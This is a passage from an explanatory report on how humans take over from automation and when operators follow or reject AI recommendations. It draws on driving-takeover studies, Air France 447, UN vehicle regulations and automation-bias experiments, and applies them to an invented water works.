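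Zhang and colleagues describe two reviews of how long a driver needs to take over. One, covering 11 studies, concluded that anything under 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other, covering 17, concluded that 10 seconds was adequate. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, a review from Virginia Tech by Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), similarly reports that previous studies suggest about 7 seconds may allow a safe takeover, and 10 are often enough after an undemanding task. A deeply absorbing task, a sudden obstacle or city traffic may require more. Hua and colleagues found no universally accepted threshold, and they want the time allowed to depend on the road, the driver's state and the task the driver has to stop.

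### Hands return before understanding

All these times end when the driver acts on the controls, but a driver can do that before knowing what to do. Taking hold of the steering wheel is one practised movement. To understand the traffic, a driver has to look in several places and watch a car in the mirror long enough to judge whether it is closing in. When a signal has one fixed response, the driver can respond without understanding the traffic. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, people who only had to brake for a red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds on average.

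The harder swerving that Louw and colleagues found after a minute of automated driving is one sign of the gap.

Extra time seems to improve the quality of takeovers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Liang (2025) says the 2019 meta-analysis showed that longer time budgets make takeovers better as well as slower. But Martens and Zhang state that the meta-analysis studied takeover time, not quality. The finding that quality improves came from the much smaller review of eleven studies.

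In a newer experiment, *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reacting from understanding. They turned the console of a surgical robot into a driving simulator because its operator can see the picture only with their head inside. Fifteen drivers kept their heads out and typed a text message while the car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded, three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian had stepped into the road in two of the four scenarios and was safely on the sidewalk in the other two. Participants knew that unnecessary braking carried a penalty. After each scenario, they answered questions about what they had seen.

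A driver who brakes at every alarm would have an excellent reaction time in this test but respond wrongly in half the scenarios. Three seconds is very little time to choose the right response. For transitions with no immediate hazard, Levendovics and colleagues cite takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

The control-room equivalent of reaction time is how quickly the operator acknowledges an alarm. This is easy to record, but a manager can learn almost nothing from it about the 6 minutes of diagnosis that follow. Rewarding fast acknowledgement may encourage operators to silence alarms before reading them.

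### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 took over almost immediately but never understood what was happening. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight in its 2012 final report.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became unreliable. At 02:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The captain was resting, so the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night, at an altitude where it is sensitive to control inputs. Within about two seconds, one of them announced that he had the controls, which was a very fast takeover by the measure used in the driving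 studies.

He then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The probes were blocked for only about a minute, but the crew did not regain their understanding of the situation when the probes cleared.

The indications made the pilots' task harder. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed became valid again and the warning returned. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and returned several times, and at times indicated that the nose should go up. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a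 half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

According to the BEA, the crew never identified the stall. It also found that the co-pilots had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so the handover was not the only cause. But the automation handled several of the seven steps badly. It gave up control without a transition, just as its own information failed. It alerted the crew that the autopilot was off without making the cause clear, and the stall warning resumed when the pilots correctly lowered the nose. The equivalent at the water works would be an alarm that stops when a reading goes off the scale. Designers can prevent this by having the display show "reading invalid" and keeping the alarm on until a valid reading shows that the danger is over.

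### What the rules for cars require

The most detailed takeover rules for level 3 cars are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. Many of its requirements correspond to the steps above:

- The takeover request must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration. It must become stronger after 4 seconds at the latest, and by then it must include vibration unless the car is standing still.
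- Films, emails and anything else on the car's own screens must stop as soon as the request begins.
- The car keeps driving during the request. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it.
- Taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. The driver can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.
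- The car must indicate that the system is off, and it may not switch to another system that continuously steers or controls the speed.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop. It may not begin this manoeuvre until at least 10 seconds after the request started, except after a severe failure, when it may begin immediately. Hua and colleagues describe this as a requirement to provide at least 10 seconds for the transition, but the rule doesn't guarantee that a hazard will be 10 seconds away. For unexpected roadworks, the car makes the request only when it detects them. The car must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, so an inattentive driver is not the only protection.

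The rule is stricter for events the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. A car that stays at 130 km/h during a 10-second request covers 361 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The request must therefore start at least 19 seconds and about 520 metres before the event. At 60 km/h, the figures are 14 seconds and about 200 metres.

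In June 2026, a UN forum approved a broader regulation on automated driving systems, but it was still pending in early December 2026. The official notice (United Nations, 2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months from 30 July to object to the draft, numbered 185, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had earlier reported that the regulation was expected to enter into force in about a month.

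According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new regulation relies less on fixed tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring once the cars are on the road. It also seems to move closer to checking the driver's awareness. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises working papers on the draft from that spring. According to one, the car should continuously present enough information for the user to take over. Another divides the area a driver should look at into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments, and notes that in some situations a driver may need to have looked at more than one. By contrast, looking at the road ahead is enough under Regulation 157.

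The UN has also prepared a companion rule for countries that use a different approval system. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, a car that needs a "fallback user" must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If they don't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it covers level 3 and level 4 vehicles and requires level 3 vehicles to be able to monitor the driver's readiness to take over. A Beijing newspaper report, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), adds that the standard specifies when and how a vehicle must carry out its minimal-risk strategy. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate to the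 UN talks said the national rule was based on the draft of the sister rule, with more detailed provisions. None of these rules settles who is liable if a driver ignores a request to take over.

### Sleeping drivers and empty seats

A takeover request works only if someone can respond to it. Hua and colleagues report studies of automated driving in which people slept, left the driver's seat or drove under the influence. They attribute misuse to causes including too much trust, overestimating what the system can do, and confusion about which mode it is in. Designers can foresee this behaviour, so they can't treat it as purely the driver's fault.

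Under the United Nations rule for lane keeping, the car must request a takeover if the driver is out of the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. Sleep is harder to detect. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a head movement or use of the controls, have shown that the driver is available within the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, which must turn into a takeover request after 15 seconds at most. The fallback stop begins 10 seconds after that at the earliest. A car that complies with the rule could therefore drive for 55 seconds or more after the last sign of an available driver before it begins to stop.

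This is probably acceptable, because a level 3 car should be able to handle those 55 seconds by itself. But the check tests whether the driver is available, so a driver engrossed in a film can pass it by blinking and moving their head.

A chair sensor would not suit a control room, since the operator's job includes walking around the site. The invented water works could instead check whether the operator responds to the adviser's recommendations, which arrive throughout the shift. If one goes unanswered for, say, 15 minutes, the system could phone the operator, and then the on-call engineer. This would detect an operator who is asleep or ill, but not one who accepts every recommendation without looking.

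### Control transfer outside vehicles

No rule as specific as Regulation 157 applies to control rooms in general. The closest is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary 2024 technical specification on keeping AI systems controllable. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, says the specification emphasises observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty, and verification of controllability. The paper infers that infrastructure should get more autonomous AI only where people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take control in time.

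A plant can turn the four into questions about its own takeovers. For the failed filter, they might be:

- Can the operator see what the automation is doing to each valve?
- Does one action transfer the filters to manual control while the dosing stays automatic?
- What does the system do if the meters disagree halfway through the transfer?
- Has anyone tested this on the real equipment, or only on paper?

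Sharma and Pursiainen, like Ghanem, distinguish supervising a system from approving its actions. The difference matters for the time budget because a slow response leaves the machine's action in place when the operator only supervises, but means that nothing happens when the operator has to approve. The water works' diversion should therefore start unless the operator stops it. For restoring service after a failure, Sharma and Pursiainen have a person approve the action first, because errors could do serious harm.

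Designers should not expect too much from an operator who takes over in a crisis. Stress and too much information make people's attention more selective and reduce their tolerance for complexity, so the takeover screen should show less information than the normal one and present it more plainly.

### Fallback and safe states

What counts as a safer state for the fallback to reach depends on what the machine is running.

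In a car, the fallback is to stop. Hua and colleagues compare three level 3 cars that were on sale by 2025, though some carmakers have since pulled back from level 3. The Honda moves to the outermost lane or the shoulder, if the road has one, before stopping. The Mercedes-Benz and BMW cars stop in their own lane with hazard lights on, and the Mercedes also calls the emergency services. Stopping is fairly safe in a traffic jam but hazardous in a fast lane, which is why the UN permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the fallback. The new regulation's term for the result, "mitigated risk condition", reflects the fact that stopping reduces the risk without removing it.

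In a plant, the fallback usually stops a flow, a reaction or a source of heat, and the resulting state may be safe only for a while. Closing the outlet at the water works keeps dirty water out of the town, but in the invented example the stored water runs out after eight hours, leaving none for drinking or fighting fires. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and needs cooling for a long time. A duty table should therefore state how long each fallback is safe and name the person who must act before that time runs out.

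An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its nearest equivalent to a safe state is steady flight at a safe speed and height. That lasts only until the fuel runs out, and a pilot or an automated system still has to land the aircraft. Steady flight also depends on working instruments. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings it needed for steady flight had become unreliable.

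Some processes have no safe state. Disconnecting customers to protect a power grid causes the blackout that the protection was meant to prevent. A surgical robot can freeze, but the patient still needs someone to finish the operation. In these cases, designers can use a second controller that works from separate sensors, or hand over one function at a time while the automation keeps the rest. For the fastest failures, such as cascading faults in a grid, Sharma and Pursiainen leave the first response entirely to automation, because people cannot react in time.

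A duty to be ready is enough only if the machine has a safe state, in which it can hold things steady until the operator understands the situation. Without one, the operator needs a duty to monitor, because they have to be following the process before anything goes wrong.

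## Why people follow wrong recommendations

For most decisions at the invented water works, the operator only has to accept or reject the AI adviser's recommendation, not take over. In an average shift, two of the recommendations are wrong. In experiments, people have followed anywhere from under a tenth to about two thirds of the wrong recommendations they were given.

### Commission and omission

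Following a wrong recommendation is an error of commission. Suppose weed covers one of the two meters measuring the river's cloudiness at the same invented works, and that meter's reading jumps. The adviser relies on that meter and recommends more coagulant. The other meter's reading, on the same screen, hasn't changed, but the operator approves the dose without looking at that reading.

An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. Suppose the water leaving filter 2 gets slightly cloudier every hour, but not enough to trigger the alarm. The adviser makes no recommendation, and the operator takes that to mean the filter is fine. Complacency can lead to this error.

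A problem the system fails to flag is harder to catch than a wrong recommendation, because nothing on the screen prompts the operator to check. The operator will notice it only if they are already looking for problems.

### The founding experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator on a PC. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right.

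The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students did this even though they didn't think the aid was perfect. On average, they estimated that its instructions were correct 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%.

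The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A manager who looked only at the totals would have seen an improvement and missed the new kind of error.

The students had little at stake, but professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error.

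When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An operator who honestly recalls checking the second meter may not have done so. For incident investigators, a log of which screens the operator opened is better evidence than the operator's memory.

### Pathologists with an AI model

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with estimates from a real AI model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a time limit of 10 seconds each.

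Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one type of DNA test. A case counted if the participant's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the AI's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. In 29 other cases, the AI's estimate was on the correct side and the participant moved from the wrong side to the correct one.

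By this count, the advice did slightly more harm than good. Yet the participants' average error fell, from about 14 percentage points to 12 without the time limit and from 15 to 12 with it. Both can be true because the count leaves out even large improvements that don't cross the threshold, but includes a small shift across it as a full error.

The 7% figure could understate or overstate how often people follow wrong recommendations. It may be too low because it is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side for a quarter of the images, participants would have followed it in 38 of 140 such cases, or 27%. The figure may also be too high because no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two estimates of a difficult image.

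Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately. Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, whether or not it changes the decision. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 20% and the pathologist's final estimate is 30%, the weight is 0.5 because the pathologist moved halfway to the AI's estimate. The final estimate is still above 25%, so this is anchoring but not automation bias.

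The average was 0.51 on a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1. This alone isn't evidence of a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving about halfway is reasonable if the advice is independent and well meant, and that people usually move only about 30%. More worryingly, participants still moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far.

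Time pressure did not change the number of automation bias cases, which was 19 both with and without the time limit. It raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.54. In the automation bias cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the time limit and 19 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

### Cadets and the public

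*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They were then usually given advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

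The main analysis covers the easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues also give lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those with correct advice.

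The cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of rounds) than when told testing was still under way (4.6%). Members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task. They scored 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have a good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

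Neither the pathology experiment nor this one could measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice a problem that the AI had missed. Most of the evidence on omission therefore comes from older studies.

### What makes people follow wrong advice

People often attribute the following of wrong recommendations to "over-reliance". In *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026) found that earlier reviews use the word for both a cause and a result. Attributing a wrong dose to over-reliance in an incident report only restates the error, without explaining why it happened. Some more specific causes have more evidence than others.

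**The effort of checking.** Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found automation bias even in people with only one task, and suggested that it could arise because the machine's output is hard to verify. If so, the invented water works is at risk, because testing a hand sample takes 15 minutes and accepting a recommendation takes seconds. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they could check them by looking at another part of the same screen.

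**Workload.** A recommendation is most tempting when the operator is busy with something else. The students were steering the whole time, and the 1993 complacency experiments showed that people catch far more automation failures when they have no other task. The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. Rosbach and colleagues mention one earlier experiment in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

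In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. At the invented water works, the operator sees 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, and if the errors occur at random, about one shift in eight has none. An operator could easily have several good days and stop checking the recommendations.

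Even partial trust can cause errors. The students in Skitka's experiment followed wrong instructions even though they thought the aid was wrong almost a fifth of the time. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), although Skitka's discussion describes the relationship the other way round.

**Low confidence in one's own judgement.** In 1992, Lee and Moray found that people tend to follow automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The pathology experiment is consistent with this, but the effect was small. The reliance score fell by 0.03 for each additional point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, and by 0.06 for each additional point of experience, on a four-point scale.

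By contrast, participants who felt surer of their estimates after seeing the advice had relied on it more. Participants also felt surer with AI than without it. So an operator who says "I'm certain" after reading a recommendation may feel that way only because they received one.

**Fluent wording** is a plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence for it. Rosbach and colleagues note that chatbots' human-like style can produce unwarranted trust. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. But explanations add content as well as fluency. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to give people the same wrong advice in polished and clumsy versions.

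People may follow wrong recommendations because they believe someone else is accountable. After the flights, Skitka asked the students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the events. Those who agreed more strongly had followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66, the strongest that Skitka reports for either error. However, some students may have been excusing mistakes they had already made.

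Telling people they are accountable may not stop them from following wrong recommendations. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots in their study accountable for their performance, and it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

In another of Skitka's experiments, students working in pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. There were 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs, and each pair had a pilot and a co-pilot who were both told to monitor the instruments. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, much as an engineer covering the console at a real plant would have other work. Each partner may have assumed that the other was checking, as can happen when a duty table is unclear.

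### Do experts make the same mistakes?

Many experiments on AI advice use people recruited online, who earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if they are wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) argues that this explains much of the reported automation bias. It counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their own work.

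Three studies tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker automation bias. (This makes ten studies, so the survey's count is off by one.) All four studies that found no automation bias also used experts doing realistic tasks.

The groups differ in more than motivation. Experts know more, so they can better recognise a wrong answer. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked for predictions, which are harder to check than judgements about the present. Ziadeh and Knoche acknowledge that this could have increased the bias. An experiment that paid online workers for accuracy, or gave experts and novices the same task, would separate these explanations better than a comparison between studies.

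Experts also follow wrong recommendations in some experiments. The pilots and pathologists were professionals doing something close to their real jobs, not people rushing through online tasks for money. *AI Consilium* also describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate when the AI's recommendations were systematically biased. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect.

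The objection is strongest against the highest rates, but it also applies to some extent to the lower ones. Skitka's students took part for course credit, so the 65% figure is probably a poor guide to behaviour in a control room. The pathologists volunteered for an online test that affected no patients, and Rosbach and colleagues accept that these participants may have been less careful than at work.

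The invented water works has two shifts a day, so its operators see about 1,460 wrong recommendations a year. Even if they followed only 8.3% of them, as the cadets did, they would accept about 120. Most of these, such as a slightly wasteful pump schedule, would do little harm, but a few could involve chlorine. Nobody knows whether the cadets' rate applies to operators, who know their plant far better than cadets know aircraft but also have months to get used to the adviser.

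### When following the advice is right

None of this means the operator should be suspicious of every recommendation. Suppose a decision at the water works has two options, such as raising the dose or leaving it alone. The adviser is right 95% of the time, and an operator working alone would be right 85% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) If their errors are independent, they disagree in two situations:

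- The adviser is right and the operator is wrong: 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of decisions.
- The operator is right and the adviser is wrong: 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25% of decisions.

When the operator and the adviser disagree, the adviser is therefore right 77% of the time (14.25 out of 18.5). An operator with no other evidence should follow it, and will sometimes be wrong. Those errors count as over-reliance under the definition used here, even though the decision to follow the adviser was reasonable.

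Better evidence can justify overriding the adviser. If a hand sample is right 99% of the time, it is right in about 84% of its disagreements with the adviser. So the operator in the jammed-sensor example made a mistake by trusting the recommendation over the chlorine sample. In general, an operator who has a hunch that the adviser is wrong should check it against an independent reading before overriding the adviser.

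A high acceptance rate therefore proves nothing. The table shows three operators at the fictional plant on a shift with two wrong recommendations. We assume that an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation then makes the right decision.

| Operator (invented figures) | Recommendations accepted | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 40 of 40 | 38 |
| Rejects the two wrong ones | 38 of 40 | 40 |
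| Rejects two correct ones | 38 of 40 | 36 |

The second and third operators have the same acceptance rate, but the second made no mistakes and the third made four. The third also did worse than the operator who accepted everything. A manager who sets a target for rejections, to prove that people are checking, could end up with more operators like the third.

### Rejecting advice that is right

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, partly because it is harder to see. When an operator rejects a correct recommendation and the result is poor, it looks like an ordinary human error, whereas following a wrong recommendation leaves both the recommendation and the bad result in the log.

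Trials in which physicians used language models suggest that under-reliance is common. According to *AI Consilium*, Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In a second trial, in 2025, of decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that gave its opinion either before or after the physician's. Both arrangements improved diagnosis, but physicians using the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

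If the physicians had accepted the AI's advice whenever it was better than their own judgment, the combination should have come out ahead. One likely reason it didn't is that they rejected good advice, but some of them may have asked poor questions and never received it.

The study of pathologists provides clearer evidence. They crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates, and Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was right. The more experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protects them when it is wrong but means they benefit less when it is right.

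Kahn and colleagues report much higher rates of rejecting correct advice, but almost certainly overstate them. They classify 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's as "algorithm aversion", meaning that the participant rejected correct advice. The cadets' 516 rounds are close to the 524 expected if the analysis included every easier round with AI advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

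Under-reliance can be as deadly as over-reliance. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own.

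## Checking AI recommendations

Having operators test each recommendation, and spend the most time where a mistake would do the most harm, is more useful than telling them to trust the machine less or more. Operators who trust it less accept fewer wrong recommendations but reject more correct ones, and trusting it more has the opposite effect.

### Four questions about one recommendation

Suppose the AI adviser at the invented water works recommends raising the coagulant dose from 30 to 36 milligrams per litre. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The operator asks four questions:

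1. Is the recommendation inside the range in which engineers tested the adviser? They tested it with river cloudiness between 5 and 50 units, and the river is at 38. Outside that range, the adviser's track record would mean nothing and the operator would have to decide without it.
2. Does it fit an independent reading? The second river meter, which the adviser doesn't use, shows 37.
3. Can the operator undo it, and until when? The dose can go back within a minute, although water that has already received it will still pass through the filters.
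4. What happens if it is wrong? The filters clog early and need extra washing, which takes about 40 minutes of work.

These answers are reassuring, so the operator accepts. The review fits into the four minutes that the shift schedule allows for each recommendation. Other answers call for other responses:

| Response | When it fits | A useful record (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | The independent reading agrees, and a mistake would be cheap or easy to undo | "Second meter 37, agrees" |
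| Check further | The readings conflict, or a mistake would be serious | "Meters 20 units apart, sampling the river" |
| Modify | The direction is right but the size is doubtful | "Raised to 33 only, will look at filters at 15:00" |
| Reject | Independent evidence contradicts it | "Hand sample shows low chlorine, sensor suspect" |

Modifying a recommendation can feel more careful than it is. If a faulty meter caused the recommendation, making half the change is still a mistake. A smaller step makes sense when the operator can see its effect before taking the next one.

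The operator should record the reason as well as the decision. An entry of only "Agreed" is useless to an investigator, and the operator's later memory may be wrong, like that of the pilots who remembered signs that had never appeared. Engineers can also use the records to count how often each kind of recommendation was wrong.

The same four questions apply when the AI recommends changing nothing. In the example of the jammed chlorine sensor, leaving the dose alone was the error, even though a recommendation like that looks harmless because nobody has to act on it.

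### When a further check is worth its cost

Some recommendations pass the review and are still wrong. A further check, such as comparing several hours of trends from separate instruments, would catch more of them but takes time. Whether it is worth the time depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if the error gets through.
- *c* is the cost of the check, in the same unit as *L*.
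- *d* is how much the check adds to the chance of catching an error. If the review alone catches a share *a* of errors, and the review plus the check catches a share *b*, then *d* = *b* − *a*.

Without the check, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *a*) × *L*. With it, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *b*) × *L*, plus *c*. The second total is smaller when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

At the invented water works, *p* is 0.05. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the review catches 20% of wrong recommendations and a three-minute check raises this to 90%, so *d* is 0.7. If an error would cause 200 minutes of extra work, the left side is 0.05 × 0.7 × 200 = 7 minutes, which exceeds 3, so the operator should check. If an error would cause only 40 minutes of extra work, as with the coagulant dose, the left side is 1.4 minutes and the check isn't worth it. The break-even point is about 86 minutes of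 extra work.

Checking all 40 recommendations would take two hours of the 12-hour shift. It would use a third of the operator's 355 unscheduled minutes and catch an average of 1.4 more errors.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to AI, includes the work of redoing a task after catching an error, which this rule omits. The engineer can account for it by subtracting the time for redoing the task from *L*. If working out a new dose by hand takes 20 minutes, the 200-minute loss becomes 180 and the result drops from 7 to 6.3, which still justifies the check.

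Another assumption of the model is that the first minutes of checking catch the obvious errors and deeper checks take longer. The operator should therefore apply the rule to each step separately. Suppose a 15-minute hand sample would raise the chance of catching an error from 90% to 98%. With *p* at 0.05, the sample is worth taking only if the loss exceeds 3,750 minutes. But *p* rises if the three-minute check contradicts the adviser. If that check flags 90% of wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones, a flagged recommendation has a 49% chance of being wrong, and the sample is worth taking for much smaller losses.

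A check is justified if it costs less than the loss it prevents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on AI that writes software, sets a stricter standard: "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." Few checks at a plant could meet this literally, because accepting a recommendation takes seconds. Still, the stricter standard is probably a better guide to what a tired operator will do, which is a reason to make checks as quick as possible.

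### Limits of the rule

Nobody knows *p* exactly. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which studies when to pay for human verification of cheap AI judgements, estimates unknown error patterns from a pilot in which people judge the same items as the AI. A water company could do the same, but a small pilot would give only a rough estimate. If engineers examine 100 recommendations and find five errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. The break-even loss would be between about 40 and more than 200 minutes, which covers both examples above.

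Errors also cluster in particular tasks, so a buyer who looks only at average accuracy can miss them. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested AI models on tasks for regulated firms. One model was 92.7% accurate overall but only 31.9% accurate on reconciling statements.

The rule's results can reverse when errors cluster in certain conditions. Suppose 10 of the 40 recommendations at the invented works come while the river is changing fast, and 14% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the other 30. The average is still two errors a shift, but the 40-minute loss now justifies a check when the river is changing fast (0.14 × 0.7 × 40 = 3.9), while even the 200-minute loss doesn't in calm conditions (0.02 × 0.7 × 200 = 2.8). Engineers should therefore estimate *p* separately for each kind of recommendation and condition.

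The operator should always check an action that is irreversible or critical to safety, even when the calculation favors skipping the check. Nobody can sensibly convert a town's exposure to unsafe water into minutes of work, and an estimate of *L* that is a hundred times too low would make the check seem not worth doing. The rule also uses averages, which are a poor guide when a single error could be disastrous. At the water works, these actions include changes to the chlorine dose and to the water source.

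An operator shouldn't have to do this arithmetic during a shift. The process engineer can do it in advance and have the screen mark the recommendations that need a further check. If 14 of the 40 are marked, the checks take 42 minutes plus any hand samples. The operator should also check one or two unmarked recommendations at random each shift, because otherwise nobody would notice if the error rate among the unmarked ones rose.

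### Deciding before seeing the advice

A check is weaker if the operator already knows the adviser's answer. One remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

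Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a warning when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table gives the share who picked the right ingredient.

| Condition | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
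| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

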